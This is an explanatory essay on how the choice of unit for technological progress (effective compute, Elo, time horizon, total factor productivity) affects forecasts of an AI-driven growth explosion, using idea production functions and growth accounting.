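# Measuring technological progress for forecasts of an AI-driven growth explosion

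## What a growth-explosion forecast needs to measure

A growth explosion is a period in which technology or economic output grows far faster than it does today and the growth keeps speeding up. The idea that artificial intelligence could cause one goes back at least to 1965, when the mathematician I. J. Good argued that a machine better than people at every intellectual activity could design even better machines. *Definitions of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, 2026) collects terms that writers have coined since. Some of these terms describe growth in output. Tom Davidson set the threshold for "explosive growth" at 30 percent a year in gross world product, and William Nordhaus set his at 20 percent. The world economy now grows at about 3 percent a year. Other terms describe progress in AI itself. In a software intelligence explosion, AI systems improve their own software, which makes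 them better researchers, and progress accelerates even though hardware and human staff stay fixed.

Forecasts of AI's effect on economic growth differ widely. The economist Daron Acemoglu expects AI to add less than 2 percent to US GDP over ten years, while others claim that world output could grow by more than 30 percent every year (Potlogea and Ho, 2025, *AI and explosive growth redux*).

Many forecasters express the speed-up as a multiple. 80,000 Hours, a careers-advice organisation, writes in *How AI-driven feedback loops could make things very crazy, very fast* that societal change could become 10 or even 100 times faster. A forecaster who says that progress will become ten times faster needs to specify what they are measuring. If it is world output, annual growth rises from 3 to 30 percent. If it is AI software, the forecaster has to choose one of many possible units of software progress.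 In *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, Davidson and Houlden (2025) use effective compute, which is physical computation multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms running on it. Effective compute for AI training has recently risen about tenfold a year, so they count each tenfold rise as one "year of AI progress". They estimate a roughly 20 percent chance that ten such years of progress will happen in one year, which would be a ten-billion-fold rise in effective compute.

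Even a single simulation can produce very different multiples. In *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026), by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, most runs end in 2035 with AI efficiency up by a factor of 1,000 to 10 million and research output up by a factor of 300 to 3,000. METR (2026) lists two key uncertainties behind AI timelines, one of which is how to measure algorithmic progress at all.

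### The idea production function

Most quantitative forecasts use some version of an equation that the economist Charles Jones proposed in 1995:

dA/dt = δ · R^λ · A^(1−β)

A is the technology level. It usually means productivity in a model of a national economy, and it may mean the efficiency of AI software in a model of AI progress. The left-hand side is the amount by which A rises per unit of time. R is research effort, which modellers count in researchers, dollars or computation. The constant δ only converts units, so counting researchers in thousands changes δ but not the forecast.

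The equation is easier to read after dividing both sides by A, which turns the left-hand side into a growth rate:

growth rate of A = δ · R^λ / A^β

The duplication parameter λ accounts for crowding in research. Trammell (2026), in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, contrasts research with ordinary production. A factory owner who doubles every input can at least double output, but two research teams that do the same work achieve almost nothing more than one team would, because one copy of a blueprint is as useful as two. With λ = 1, doubling the number of researchers doubles the speed of progress; with λ = 0.5, it raises the speed by only 41 percent. Whatever the value of λ, the equation allows progress to be arbitrarily fast if R is large enough. Trammell finds that implausible and proposes an equation with a ceiling on speed,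 one of several alternatives to the standard form.

The difficulty parameter β measures how quickly new ideas get harder to find as A rises. For a research team of fixed size, each doubling of A halves the growth rate of A if β = 1, cuts it to a quarter if β = 2, and leaves it unchanged if β = 0. A negative β would mean that each discovery makes the next one easier.

The ratio λ/β has a name of its own, the returns to research effort, or r. It comes out of the equation in two steps. If A grows at a steady rate, then R^λ has to rise exactly as fast as A^β, since otherwise the growth rate would drift. So λ times the growth rate of R equals β times the growth rate of A, and dividing gives

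r = λ/β = growth rate of A / growth rate of R

The parameter r is the number of times the technology level, A, doubles when cumulative research input doubles once. Epoch AI's *Do the Returns to Software R&D Point Towards a Singularity?* reports that Nicholas Bloom and colleagues found r of about 0.32 for the US economy as a whole, while its own replication gave about 0.25. At 0.32, doubling cumulative research input raises A by about a quarter.

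### Fading, exponential and finite-time growth

As long as people do the research, R grows because firms and governments hire more researchers, and an r of 0.32 is compatible with long stretches of steady growth. The picture changes once AI does the research, because R then depends on A. Epoch AI, a research group that studies trends in AI, takes the simplest case. Let A be the number of human-equivalent research hours that a given amount of computation yields, and let c be a fixed stock of computers. Research effort is then c times A. Substituting this for R gives

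growth rate of A = δ · c^λ · A^(λ−β)

The sign of the exponent λ − β determines how the growth rate changes as A rises. If β is larger (r < 1), growth slows. If the two are equal, the growth rate stays constant. If λ is larger (r > 1), growth speeds up.

Forethought's *Once AI Research is Automated, Will AI Progress Accelerate?* (2025) illustrates the loop with an example. A system has 200 units of input, produces 20 units of output and reinvests a tenth of that output, so its inputs grow by 1 percent. If it produces 40 units once its inputs reach 400, it reinvests 4 and its inputs still grow by 1 percent. If it instead produces 80, it reinvests 8 and growth rises to 2 percent. If output quadruples again, to 320, when inputs reach 800, growth rises to 4 percent.

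The equation also implies that each doubling of A takes 2^(β−λ) times as long as the one before. If λ = 1 and the first doubling takes a year, the sequence runs as follows.

| r | β | First doubling | Second | Third | Fourth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 | 12 months | 24 months | 48 months | 96 months |
| 1 | 1 | 12 months | 12 months | 12 months | 12 months |
| 2 | 0.5 | 12 months | 8.5 months | 6 months | 4.2 months |

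With r = 0.5, A rises without limit, but its growth rate keeps falling. With r = 1, A grows exponentially. With r = 2, the doubling times shrink so fast that infinitely many doublings fit into about 41 months. Mathematicians call this hyperbolic growth.

The value of r determines which of these patterns occurs, but not its pace. With λ = 0.5 and β = 0.25, r is again 2, but each doubling takes 84 percent as long as the last instead of 71 percent, and the blow-up comes after more than six years instead of three and a half. A forecaster who wants dates therefore needs separate values for λ and β, as well as a value for δ.

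No real quantity becomes infinite. Forethought expects r to fall below 1 as a technology nears its physical limits, so that an explosion is the steep part of an S-curve. Its historical example is world population, which took 1,100 years to grow from about 200 million to 400 million and 60 years to grow from 1.6 billion to 3.2 billion. Epoch AI cautions that the simple equation overstates the case for an explosion if research also needs experiments and better software does not greatly reduce the resources those experiments require.

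Older writing on the subject uses a different threshold number, k, which is easy to confuse with r. In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, Yudkowsky (2013) borrowed k from nuclear physics, where it is the average number of new neutrons that result from one neutron. In the Chicago reactor of 1942, k reached 1.0006 and the neutron count doubled every two minutes. A k slightly above 1 therefore means exponential growth, with doublings at a constant pace, whereas an r above 1 means that each doubling comes sooner than the last.

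### Requirements for a unit

The algebra works for any A, but whether the result is meaningful depends on the unit the forecaster uses to measure A. A usable unit has to meet three requirements.

A growth-explosion forecast needs a measure of the technology that feeds back into research. Replacing R with c times A was valid only because Epoch AI had defined A as research hours per unit of computation. Much of the available data measures something else. Epoch AI acknowledges that its computer vision series measures how efficiently developers can train a system, and that its reinforcement learning series measures how much practice a system needs to learn a game. Neither series measures how many research hours a computer can deliver, so an r of 1 in those series need not mark the border between fading and explosive growth. To use such a series, a forecaster has to know the conversion elasticity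 η, the percentage by which effective research effort rises when the measure rises by 1 percent. Epoch AI's simple loop sets η to 1 by definition.

Ratios of the measure must be meaningful, because the equation works with proportional growth. An ordinal scale gives only an order. *Takeoff Forecast* (Kokotajlo and Lifland, 2025) uses ordinal milestones. A superhuman coder comes before a superhuman AI researcher, who comes before a superintelligent one, but the labels alone don't specify the distances between them. On an interval scale, differences are meaningful too. In chess's Elo system, for example, a 100-point lead gives the stronger player an expected score of about 64 percent, whether the ratings are 1500 and 1600 or 2500 and 2600. But the zero of the Elo scale is arbitrary. An engine that improves from 3000 to 3300 has gained 10 percent, but if every rating were 1,000 points lower,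 the same improvement would be 15 percent. A growth rate of Elo is therefore meaningless, and so is any β computed from it. Computation has a ratio scale, which has a true zero, so a program that needs half as many operations for the same result is twice as efficient in any unit.

Data on an interval scale can sometimes be converted to a ratio scale. Developers of the chess program Stockfish estimate how many Elo points each update adds, and they know how many points the program gains from extra computing time. Epoch AI used both figures to express each update as a multiple of computing time, which is a ratio scale.

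Finally, the unit has to be observable repeatedly over time. This requirement conflicts with the need to track what feeds back. Human-equivalent research hours measure what feeds back, but no statistical office records them. GDP has a long record, but Davidson (2023), in the *Takeoff speeds report*, points out that it can diverge from AI capability, because a shortage of machines and buildings may limit output however much thinking AI systems do. Davidson preferred measures of capability for this reason and conceded that they are "mostly not straightforwardly measurable".

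### Calibrating and testing

A takeoff model predicts how fast AI capability or output grows once AI does much of the research. Researchers can use data to calibrate such a model, which means setting its parameters, or to test it, which means checking a prediction that a rival model would get wrong.

Eth and Davidson (2025) estimate r in *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* by comparing the rate at which AI software has improved with the growth in the number of researchers. They conclude that the software has probably improved faster than the number of researchers has grown, which would put r above 1. Using the ratio derived above, if efficiency doubles every year while the number of researchers doubles every fifteen months, r is 1.25.

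That calculation always produces a result, because any two growth rates have a ratio. It would give 1.25 even if efficiency simply rose over time and the researchers made no difference. Epoch AI had this problem in four areas of software where only an average rate of progress over several years was available. It could narrow the plausible range of r in each area, but with one data point per area, it could not check how well the equation fits.

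Testing two forecasting models against each other requires a change whose effect they predict differently. Slower growth in computing would be one such change. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) treats experimental computation as the only research effort in the idea production function. On that assumption, slower growth in computing also slows the discovery of better algorithms. A forecaster who extends the past trend by date would instead expect algorithms to keep improving at the old pace. After a real slowdown, at least one of these predictions would be visibly wrong. Yudkowsky asked for this kind of testability in 2013, when he proposed that each side of the debate write down its growth curves and state which possibilities the historical record rules out.

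### The main takeoff models and their units

Most current takeoff models descend from Davidson's 2023 compute-centric framework, which measures progress as growth in "2020-FLOP". A FLOP is one arithmetic operation on a computer, and a training run's size in 2020-FLOP is the number of operations developers would have needed to get the same capabilities with 2020 algorithms. It is the product of dollars spent, operations per dollar, and a software multiplier for better algorithms. In one worked example, Davidson supposes that some weaker AI takes 10^30 of these units to train and that an AI able to do all cognitive work takes 10^36. If the three factors grow at continuous rates of 30, 40 and 40 percent a year, the total grows at 110 percent, and crossing the million-fold gap takes about 13 years. The full model adds feedback from automated research, which shortens the crossing.

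Davidson measures AI's capabilities by the share of cognitive tasks it could automate, weighting each task by what people earned doing it in 2020. His headline figure is the time this share takes to rise from 20 to 100 percent. He also reports the time annual GDP growth takes to rise from 5 to 20 percent, and measures the combined thinking of people and machines by the number of remote human workers needed to match it.

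Epoch AI's *GATE* (2025), published two years later, joins a similar account of AI development to a model of the whole economy. Hardware efficiency is measured in operations per year per dollar; a leading AI chip that costs $30,000 delivers about 10^18 operations per year per dollar. Software efficiency is measured in effective operations per actual operation. If software efficiency is 4, a dollar of that chip buys 4 × 10^18 effective operations a year. Each efficiency follows its own idea production function, which uses research spending as the measure of effort and writes φ for what this text calls β. The stock of effective compute then determines which tasks AI can automate and how many digital workers it can supply. *GATE* notes that economists first used this framework for productivity across the economy, but its own model leaves out productivity growth from sources other than AI.

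The takeoff forecast behind *AI 2027*, a widely read scenario, measures progress in units of time. Kokotajlo and Lifland estimate how many years people would need to get from one milestone to the next without AI help or more computing power. Their median estimate is 19 years from a superhuman AI researcher to a superintelligent one, and 95 more to a system far better than the best human at every cognitive task. They then divide by an "AI R&D progress multiplier", the number of weeks of unaided progress that can be made in one week with AI assistance. They put it at 5 for the superhuman coder and at 25, 250 and 2,000 for the three later milestones. At a constant multiplier of 25, the 19 years would take nine months, and at 250 they would take four weeks. The simulation raises the multiplier gradually from 25 to 250, which gives about four months. Kokotajlo and Lifland later added a warning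 that the forecast rests substantially on intuitive judgement.

Its successor from the AI Futures Project, *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and colleagues, 2025), returns to effective compute. The December 2025 version extrapolates METR's time horizon to estimate how much effective compute an AI needs before it can replace a company's entire coding staff. The time horizon is the length of task, measured in skilled-human working time, that an AI system completes half the time. In 2026 the project added two alternatives to the time horizon, the speed-up that programmers get from AI and the revenue of AI companies. After coding, the next stage in the model is the automation of "research taste", the skill of choosing experiments and learning from them. Better taste is enough to accelerate progress if taste improves faster than new ideas become harder to find. With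 these changes the median date for full coding automation became three to five years later, and Kokotajlo and colleagues attribute more of the change in their views to better modelling than to new observations. The model has 33 parameters, compared with 8 in METR's simplified version.

Macroeconomists usually start from total factor productivity, or TFP, the part of output growth left over after growth in labour and capital. Jones and Tonetti (2026) use historical TFP accounts to estimate automation's contribution so far. They calculate that if US businesses had automated no new tasks after 1950, 87 percent of private-sector TFP growth up to 2023 would have disappeared. They then add an idea production function, calibrate it to this history and run it forward. Growth in these projections is slowed by weak links, tasks that hold back the rest of production until they are automated. In *A.I.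 and Our Economic Future*, Jones (2026) argues that growth accelerates only after automation has removed the vast majority of weak links.

In macroeconomic models, growth can accelerate through automated production as well as through research. Trammell and Korinek (2023), in *Economic Growth under Transformative AI*, find that fully automating production would raise growth dramatically because machines could then build more machines, while automating research alone might not. Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, connect the two routes in a model where advances in one research sector speed up research in others, and higher output funds more research in all of them. In their simulation, full automation of software research plus 5 percent automation elsewhere leads to a singularity within six years. Such a model needs a technology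 level for every sector, in units that let the modeller calculate, for example, how much a gain in chips contributes to software progress.

| Model | What counts as progress | Unit the model needs |
|---|---|---|
| Davidson, compute-centric framework | Growth in training runs, then the share of cognitive tasks AI can automate | 2020-FLOP; percent of tasks, weighted by 2020 earnings |
| *GATE* | Effective compute, from separate hardware and software efficiencies | Effective operations; operations per year per dollar |
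| Kokotajlo and Lifland, *AI 2027* takeoff forecast | Distance between capability milestones | Years of human-only software progress |
| Kokotajlo, Lifland and colleagues, AI Futures Model | Effective compute, coding automation and research taste | Effective operations, tied to task length in human working hours |
| Jones and Tonetti and other TFP-based models | Productivity of the whole economy | An index of output relative to labour and capital |

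## How the choice of unit changes the forecast

Some changes of unit, such as measuring a length in centimetres instead of inches, don't affect the growth rate. *Statistics and Theory of Measurement* (1996) describes a rule that the psychologist S. S. Stevens drew from this. Because both units are equally legitimate, researchers should use only statistics that do not depend on which one they picked.

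The candidate measures of the technology level A differ by more than a constant factor, as computer chess shows. Ord (2026) explains in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* that an Elo rating is the logarithm of a more basic quantity, playing strength, where the ratio of two players' strengths is the odds that one beats the other. Suppose a chess program gains 60 Elo points each time its code becomes twice as efficient. Sixty points multiply the odds of winning by 1.41, roughly the square root of 2, so the program's strength grows as the square root of its efficiency. Quadrupling efficiency then doubles strength and adds 120 Elo points. These three measures of the same improvement give three different growth rates. Ord notes that papers often call progress in computer chess linear because Elo ratings have risen along a roughly straight line, but they could equally call it exponential.

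### Taking a power of the measure

Let B be a new measure equal to A^φ, where φ is any positive number. In the chess example, A is efficiency, B is playing strength and φ is one half. When A rises by 1 percent, B rises by about φ percent, so B always grows φ times as fast as A:

growth rate of B = φ · δ · R^λ / A^β

To write this in terms of B alone, note that A = B^(1/φ), so A^β = B^(β/φ). Then

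growth rate of B = (φδ) · R^λ / B^(β/φ)

This is the idea production function with the constant δ replaced by φδ and the difficulty parameter β replaced by β/φ. The duplication parameter λ is unchanged. A value of β can therefore be interpreted only if the forecaster names the unit. For example, if β is 0.8 for the efficiency of a chess program, it is 1.6 for the program's strength.

To include the feedback from AI research, let R = c · A^η, where c is a fixed stock of computers and η is the conversion elasticity. In the new unit, R = c · B^(η/φ), so η becomes η/φ. Putting R = c · A^η into the original equation gives

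growth rate of A = δ · c^λ · A^(λη−β)

Growth speeds up if λη/β is above 1. In the new unit, this ratio is λ(η/φ) divided by β/φ. The φs cancel, so the ratio has the same value in both units. But λ/β becomes φλ/β, which can be any positive number, depending on φ. The simpler rule that growth explodes when r = λ/β is above 1 applies only to units for which η is 1.

Let A be the amount of research work that AI systems do per unit of computation, and suppose that λ = 1, β = 0.8 and η = 1. The condition value λη/β is then 1.25, so the growth of A accelerates. If the first doubling of A takes 12 months, each later doubling takes 87 percent as long as the one before, and infinitely many doublings fit into 93 months.

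Suppose another forecaster measures the same progress by the square root of A. For this unit β is 1.6. The square root doubles when A quadruples, so its first doubling takes 22.4 months. Research effort is proportional to A, so it also quadruples when the square root doubles. The correct η is therefore 2, and the condition value is 2/1.6, or 1.25, as before. If the forecaster instead assumes that effort is proportional to the new unit, η is 1, the condition value is 1/1.6, or 0.625, and the forecast is wrongly a fizzle.

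| Unit | β | η | λη/β | First doubling | Second | Third | Blow-up |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.8 | 1 | 1.25 | 12.0 months | 10.4 | 9.1 | Month 93 |
| Square root of A, η left at 1 | 1.6 | 1 | 0.625 | 22.4 months | 34.0 | 51.6 | Never |
| Square root of A, η converted | 1.6 | 2 | 1.25 | 22.4 months | 17.0 | 12.9 | Month 93 |

The same error can enter through historical data. In the earlier example, dividing the growth rate of efficiency by the growth rate of the number of researchers gave an r of 1.25. A forecaster who used the square root of efficiency instead would get 0.625, because the square root grows half as fast. Both calculations are correct and use equally good data.

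The equation is especially simple when φ is chosen to make A^β the unit, because β then becomes 1. In the example, the unit is A^0.8 and η is 1.25, so the conversion elasticity equals the condition value. Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho (2024), in *Estimating Idea Production*, solve the idea production function and find that A^β rises in proportion to all the research effort spent so far, after a discount for duplication. Measuring acceleration per doubling of this research total gives a result that does not depend on φ. The growth rate rises by 15 percent per doubling of A and by 32 percent per doubling of its square root, but it rises by 19 percent per doubling of A^β whether the unit is A or its square root.

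### Logarithms and bounded scales

Taking a logarithm does more than change β. If L is the natural logarithm of A, then the idea production function becomes

dL/dt = δ · R^λ · e^(−βL)

Each extra point of L multiplies the effort needed for the next point by a fixed factor, so no constant β describes the growth rate of L. An Elo rating therefore cannot replace A in the equation, even if efficiency and playing strength both can.

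Erdil and colleagues propose choosing between a series X, its logarithm and its exponential by picking the one that would eventually grow exponentially if research input did. If efficiency meets this test, the rule excludes Elo, but it doesn't distinguish efficiency from its square root, because any power of an exponential is also an exponential. Within this family of units, the forecaster still needs η.

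Taking the logarithm of a measure turns exponential growth into a straight line, so it can also change whether progress counts as accelerating. Ord gives the example of a measure that grows by 10 percent in one month, 20 percent in the next and 30 percent in the third. If the pattern continues, the measure grows roughly as e^(0.05t²), which is faster than any exponential, though it never becomes infinite at a finite date. Its logarithm rises as the square of time, so it still accelerates. The square root of that logarithm rises in a straight line, and the logarithm of the logarithm rises more and more slowly.

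Anyone looking for acceleration in AI has to choose one of these scales first. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) compares AI progress since 2023 with a straight line on four measures and finds a speed-up on three, including the logarithm of METR's time horizon. A time horizon that doubles at regular intervals counts as steady progress on that logarithmic scale, but would curve upwards and look like acceleration if plotted in hours. An exponential curve fitted to the logarithm corresponds to double-exponential growth in hours.

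Finite-time blow-ups are less sensitive to the scale. In the example with λη/β = 1.25, A completes its first three doublings in months 12, 22 and 32. The number of completed doublings is a logarithm of A, and it also rises without limit as month 93 approaches. Ord calls two measures "similar" if neither can grow without bound unless the other does. All similar measures of the same process become infinite at the same date or not at all. Any transformation that always increases and has no upper limit, such as a logarithm, root or power, produces a similar measure.

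The forecast looks different when the score has a maximum. Ord compares two measures of reliability, the mean time between failures (how long a system works on average before it makes a mistake) and the percentage of tasks it gets right. Suppose that mistakes happen at random and every task takes an hour. A system that fails once every 10 hours then gets about 90 percent of its tasks right, one that fails every 100 hours gets 99 percent right, and one that fails every 1,000 hours gets 99.9 percent right. If the time between failures went to infinity next June, the percentage would reach 100 at the same time, and nothing else remarkable would have to happen.

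Physicists call this sort of infinity, which comes from the choice of coordinates, a coordinate singularity. Karl Schwarzschild's 1916 description of a black hole had one at the event horizon, and physicists took decades to establish that the coordinates caused it. Ord makes a similar point about the METR time horizon, which resembles a mean time between failures. An infinite time horizon would mean perfect reliability on the kinds of task in the benchmark, and a system could achieve that while lacking skills the benchmark does not test.

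### Claims that depend on the unit

"Ten times faster" can mean at least three things: that a measure rises ten times as much each month, that its growth rate is ten times as high, or that progress is ten times as fast as people would have achieved without AI.

In *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) measure progress by the growth rate of software quality. They model a tenfold rise in this rate, after which a year's worth of progress at today's pace would take about five weeks. They calculate that software quality will by then have doubled about 8.5 times, a 360-fold rise. The amount gained per month would therefore be 3,600 times what it is today. If they had measured software quality by its square root, the monthly gain would have risen only 190-fold, but the growth rate would still have risen tenfold, because taking a square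 root halves the growth rate both today and later. Raising the measure to any other positive power would also leave the tenfold rise unchanged. Other transformations can change it, and some measures, such as Elo ratings, have no meaningful growth rate.

Comparing AI-aided progress with unaided progress gives the same result on any increasing scale of technology. Ord describes a case in which AI changes the path of progress from A(t) to A(10t), so that each year brings a decade of human-only progress. Researchers with AI then reach the same levels of technology as researchers without it, but sooner. Relabelling those levels doesn't change how many years either group takes to get from one to another. Kokotajlo and Lifland's progress multiplier has this advantage because it counts weeks of unaided progress.

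*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) reports a result both as a multiple and in years. In one scenario, ten years of growing AI research effort raise total factor productivity about 50-fold, which the paper equates to more than 300 years of progress without AI. If progress were measured by the square root of productivity, the increase would be only sevenfold, but the equivalent in years would be the same. The drawback of using years is that the conversion relies on an assumed baseline, since nobody can observe the next 300 years without AI.

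Dates are the most robust to the choice of unit. A chess program first reaches the level of the world champion on the same day whether the programmers track Elo, playing strength or efficiency, although the number that marks the threshold differs between scales. The order of two milestones and the time between them do not depend on the unit either. Ordinal milestones such as "superhuman coder" therefore work well in a forecast of dates.

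The table sorts common claims by what happens when someone replaces A with another increasing measure of the same thing. The last column assumes the score has not yet reached its maximum.

| Claim | Power of A | Logarithm of A | Percent correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Technology grows by 30 percent a year" | Changes | Changes | Changes |
| "λ/β is 1.25" | Changes | Changes | Changes |
| "λη/β is 1.25" | Holds | Can fail | Can fail |
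| "Progress is accelerating" (the growth rate is rising) | Holds | Can fail | Can fail |
| "The growth rate is ten times today's" | Holds | Can fail | Can fail |
| "Progress is singular" (the measure becomes infinite at a finite date) | Holds | Holds | Fails |
| "AI fits ten years of unaided progress into one" | Holds | Holds | Holds |
| "AI reaches level X by date Y" | Holds | Holds | Holds |
| "Milestone X comes 18 months before milestone Y" | Holds | Holds | Holds |

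Even the claims in the bottom rows hold only if both measures rank AI systems in the same order, and two different benchmarks may not. Lewis (2026) argues in *General capability* that every existing measure of AI captures something related to capability but not identical to it. If one benchmark tests mathematics and another tests writing, switching between them changes what is being forecast, so a date for one is no guide to a date for the other.

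### Linking the unit to research effort

Forecasting dates requires only thresholds, but deriving those dates from a feedback loop requires the condition value λη/β. Data can supply this value without settling what the technology level A is. In *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, Tadepalli (2026) writes that the technology level "has no natural units", so data can show only ratios of the parameters.

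1. Let E be the amount of research work that AI does per unit of computation. If E is proportional to A^η, then E grows η times as fast as A.
2. Over a period of steady growth, β times the growth rate of A equals λ times the growth rate of research effort R.
3. Dividing the first relation by the second removes A, which leaves

growth rate of E / growth rate of R = λη/β

Every quantity on the left side is observable, at least in principle. If E grows by 50 percent a year and research effort by 40 percent, both as continuous rates, the condition value is 1.25. The data fit η = 1 with β = 0.8 and η = 2 with β = 1.6 equally well. Further observations of E could not distinguish between the two pairs, because they describe the same facts in different units. Tadepalli splits AI progress into efficiency and the share of research tasks that AI can do, and applies the same reasoning to each.

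The method works because E already measures what feeds back into research. For most other series, the choice of η can decide the result. Chan and colleagues note that published estimates of r for AI research use training efficiency, the reduction in computation needed to train a system to a given level. Better inference efficiency, which reduces the computation needed to run a system, lets a company run proportionally more automated researchers, so η is 1. Better training efficiency produces a more capable system instead of more copies. Chan and colleagues assume that η is 1 for training efficiency too, an assumption they call "potentially questionable".

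They average estimates from three areas of AI research and get λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01, so λ/β is about 1.39 and the explosion condition holds if η is above 0.72. If a doubling of training efficiency raised effective research effort by only 41 percent, η would be 0.5 and the condition value would be 0.69, so the condition would fail. But Chan and colleagues note that even a very large number of mediocre researchers may be unable to replace one genius. In that case, more capable systems could add more to research than the linear assumption allows, and η would be above 1.

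In models of the whole economy, η can be well above 1. *Explosive growth from AI automation* (2023) describes an economy that invests one fixed share of its output in research and another in machines and other inputs that investment can build up. Let d be the percentage by which output rises when all of those inputs rise by 1 percent. The paper finds that growth is explosive when r + d is above 1. The estimate of r for the US economy is 0.32, so growth would be explosive with any d above 0.68.

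This is the same condition as the rule that r has to exceed 1, but with a larger η. A 1 percent rise in A raises output by 1 percent directly. The economy invests part of the extra output, and once its other inputs have also grown by 1 percent, output rises by a further d percent. That lets inputs grow by another d percent, which adds d² percent to output, and so on, for a total of 1/(1−d) percent. Research spending is a fixed share of output, so η is also 1/(1−d). At d = 0.68, η is about 3.1, and 0.32 times 3.1 is 1, exactly at the border. Knowing whether r exceeds 1 is therefore not enough to tell whether growth will explode, even when r is far below 1.

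The link also has to hold over the whole range of the forecast. Suppose research effort is proportional to the odds that an AI system completes a task, and a forecaster scores the system by the percentage of tasks it completes. A rise from 50 to 90 percent multiplies the odds by 9 and the score by 1.8, so the average η is 3.7. A rise from 90 to 99 percent multiplies the odds by 11 but the score by only 1.1, so the average η is 25. A forecaster who estimated η from the first rise and applied it to the second would expect research effort to grow by 42 percent, but it would grow elevenfold.

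## Total factor productivity

In most models of a national economy, the technology level A is total factor productivity, or TFP. Economists cannot observe TFP directly, so they calculate its growth as a residual through growth accounting.

### One year of growth accounting

The calculation needs three growth rates and one weight:

growth of TFP = growth of output − s · growth of capital − (1 − s) · growth of labour

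Here, s is capital's share of total costs. Cost shares can serve as weights because competitive firms pay roughly what each input adds to output. If capital accounts for 37.5 percent of costs, 1 percent more capital should add about 0.375 percent to output.

The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Total Factor Productivity* (2026) reports that output in US private business outside farming rose by 2.6 percent in 2025, while capital input rose by 2.7 percent. Labour input rose by 1.1 percent because people worked more hours and the workforce shifted towards better-paid groups. The two inputs combined grew by 1.7 percent, which implies a weight of about 0.375 for capital.

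1. Capital contributed 0.375 × 2.7, or 1.0 percentage points.
2. Labour contributed 0.625 × 1.1, or 0.7 points.
3. The two inputs together account for 1.7 points of the growth in output.
4. Subtracting 1.7 from 2.6 leaves 0.9 percent for TFP.

The Bureau works with unrounded figures and gets 0.8 percent.

TFP growth is a small difference between larger numbers, so modest errors in those numbers can cause a large proportional error in TFP growth. If statisticians had underestimated output growth by half a percentage point, the correction would raise TFP growth from 0.9 to 1.4 percent, an increase of more than half.

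News reports quote labour productivity, which is output per hour worked, more often than TFP. Labour productivity rose by 2.2 percent in 2025. The Bureau attributes 0.9 percentage points of that to more capital per hour, 0.4 points to the changing mix of workers and 0.8 points to TFP. These add up to 2.1 because of rounding.

TFP growth averaged 0.9 percent a year from 1987 to 2025. It averaged 1.3 percent from 2000 to 2007, 0.6 percent from 2007 to 2019, and 1.0 percent from 2019 to 2025. At 0.9 percent a year, TFP takes about 77 years to double. The period since 1987 therefore covers only about half a doubling, which is very little data for estimating the difficulty parameter β.

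### What else affects the residual

The Bureau lists several influences on TFP besides technology, including returns to scale, efficiency improvements and the reallocation of resources.

Idle capacity can lower measured TFP even when technology hasn't changed. Suppose demand for a factory's goods falls by 10 percent. The owner cuts working hours by 10 percent but keeps all the machines, some of which now sit idle. With the weights above, combined inputs fall by about 6 percent while output falls by 10 percent, so measured TFP drops by about 4 percent. It recovers when orders return. The economist John Fernald publishes a version of US TFP that adjusts for how intensively firms use their workers and machines.

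Reallocation can raise TFP without any invention. Suppose 100 equally skilled workers are split evenly between two industries, and each worker produces $50 an hour in the first and $100 in the second. If ten workers move from the first industry to the second, total output rises from $7,500 to $8,000 an hour, or by 6.7 percent, even though neither industry has changed its methods.

Errors in measuring inputs also end up in the residual. If capital grew one percentage point faster than the statistics show, TFP growth is overstated by about 0.375 points. The Bureau's first estimate for a new year is especially rough because the Bureau divides capital into 6 broad asset types instead of the 90 it uses for earlier years.

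A model that uses TFP as its technology level leaves out part of what research achieves, because the Bureau counts research and development and software as capital. The profit that a firm earns on its own research is therefore largely a return to capital, and TFP mainly picks up the benefits that spill over to other firms. In 2024, intellectual property of all kinds supplied 1.6 of the 2.7 percentage points of growth in capital input.

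### The productivity J-curve

Many investments in knowledge and organisation never enter the capital accounts. In an example from Sytsma (2025), *The Dynamics Behind Artificial Intelligence’s Impact on Productivity Growth*, national accountants record the $100 million a company spends on building a factory as an investment. If the company instead spends the money on developing an AI model, redesigning its procedures around the model and retraining its staff, they record much of it as an operating cost. Erik Brynjolfsson, Daniel Rock and Chad Syverson showed how this can make measured productivity fall and then rise, a pattern they named the productivity J-curve.

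A hypothetical firm produces 100 units a year with a fixed staff and fixed machines. In the first year its staff spend 5 percent of their time reorganising the work around AI, so output falls to 95 units and measured TFP falls by 5 percent. The staff have also produced a valuable new way of working, which the accounts omit. Once they finish, output rises to 108 units. Measured TFP is now almost 14 percent above its low point, but some of that rise is the return on the earlier investment. Measured TFP growth is therefore too low during the reorganisation and too high afterwards.

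Electrification also took decades to raise productivity growth. Factories could buy electric motors in the 1880s and 1890s, but many owners only replaced their steam engines with motors and kept the old layout. US productivity growth picked up in the 1920s, after factories had reorganised around motors that they could place anywhere. Computers took less time. In 1987 Robert Solow wrote, "You can see the computer age everywhere but in the productivity statistics", and productivity growth surged in the late 1990s. Sytsma notes that AI might spread faster than either technology, since firms can rent it over the internet, but that security risks and regulation could slow it.

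The J-curve makes TFP hard to use as a test of an AI explosion. Weak growth today is compatible with a large effect later. When growth picks up, technology can appear to be accelerating even if it has advanced at a constant pace. Forecasters who use the J-curve to explain a disappointing figure can make the claim testable by stating when they expect the upturn.

### New goods, free goods and the price of light

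To measure the growth of real output, statisticians have to separate changes in quantity from changes in price. If spending on phones and the price index for phones both rise by 5 percent, real output of phones appears unchanged. But if the new phones are 20 percent better, the price of a given quality has fallen by 12.5 percent and real output has risen by 20 percent. A price index that doesn't account for the improvement therefore understates productivity growth.

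*Why we won’t live in an ‘AI economy’* (2026), by the economist Diane Coyle of the Bennett School of Public Policy, cites a classic example, William Nordhaus's history of lighting. People had to work three hours to pay for one hour of comfortable reading light in the mid-nineteenth century, but less than half a second by the late twentieth, a more than 21,000-fold improvement. Some of this came from higher wages and the rest from cheaper light.

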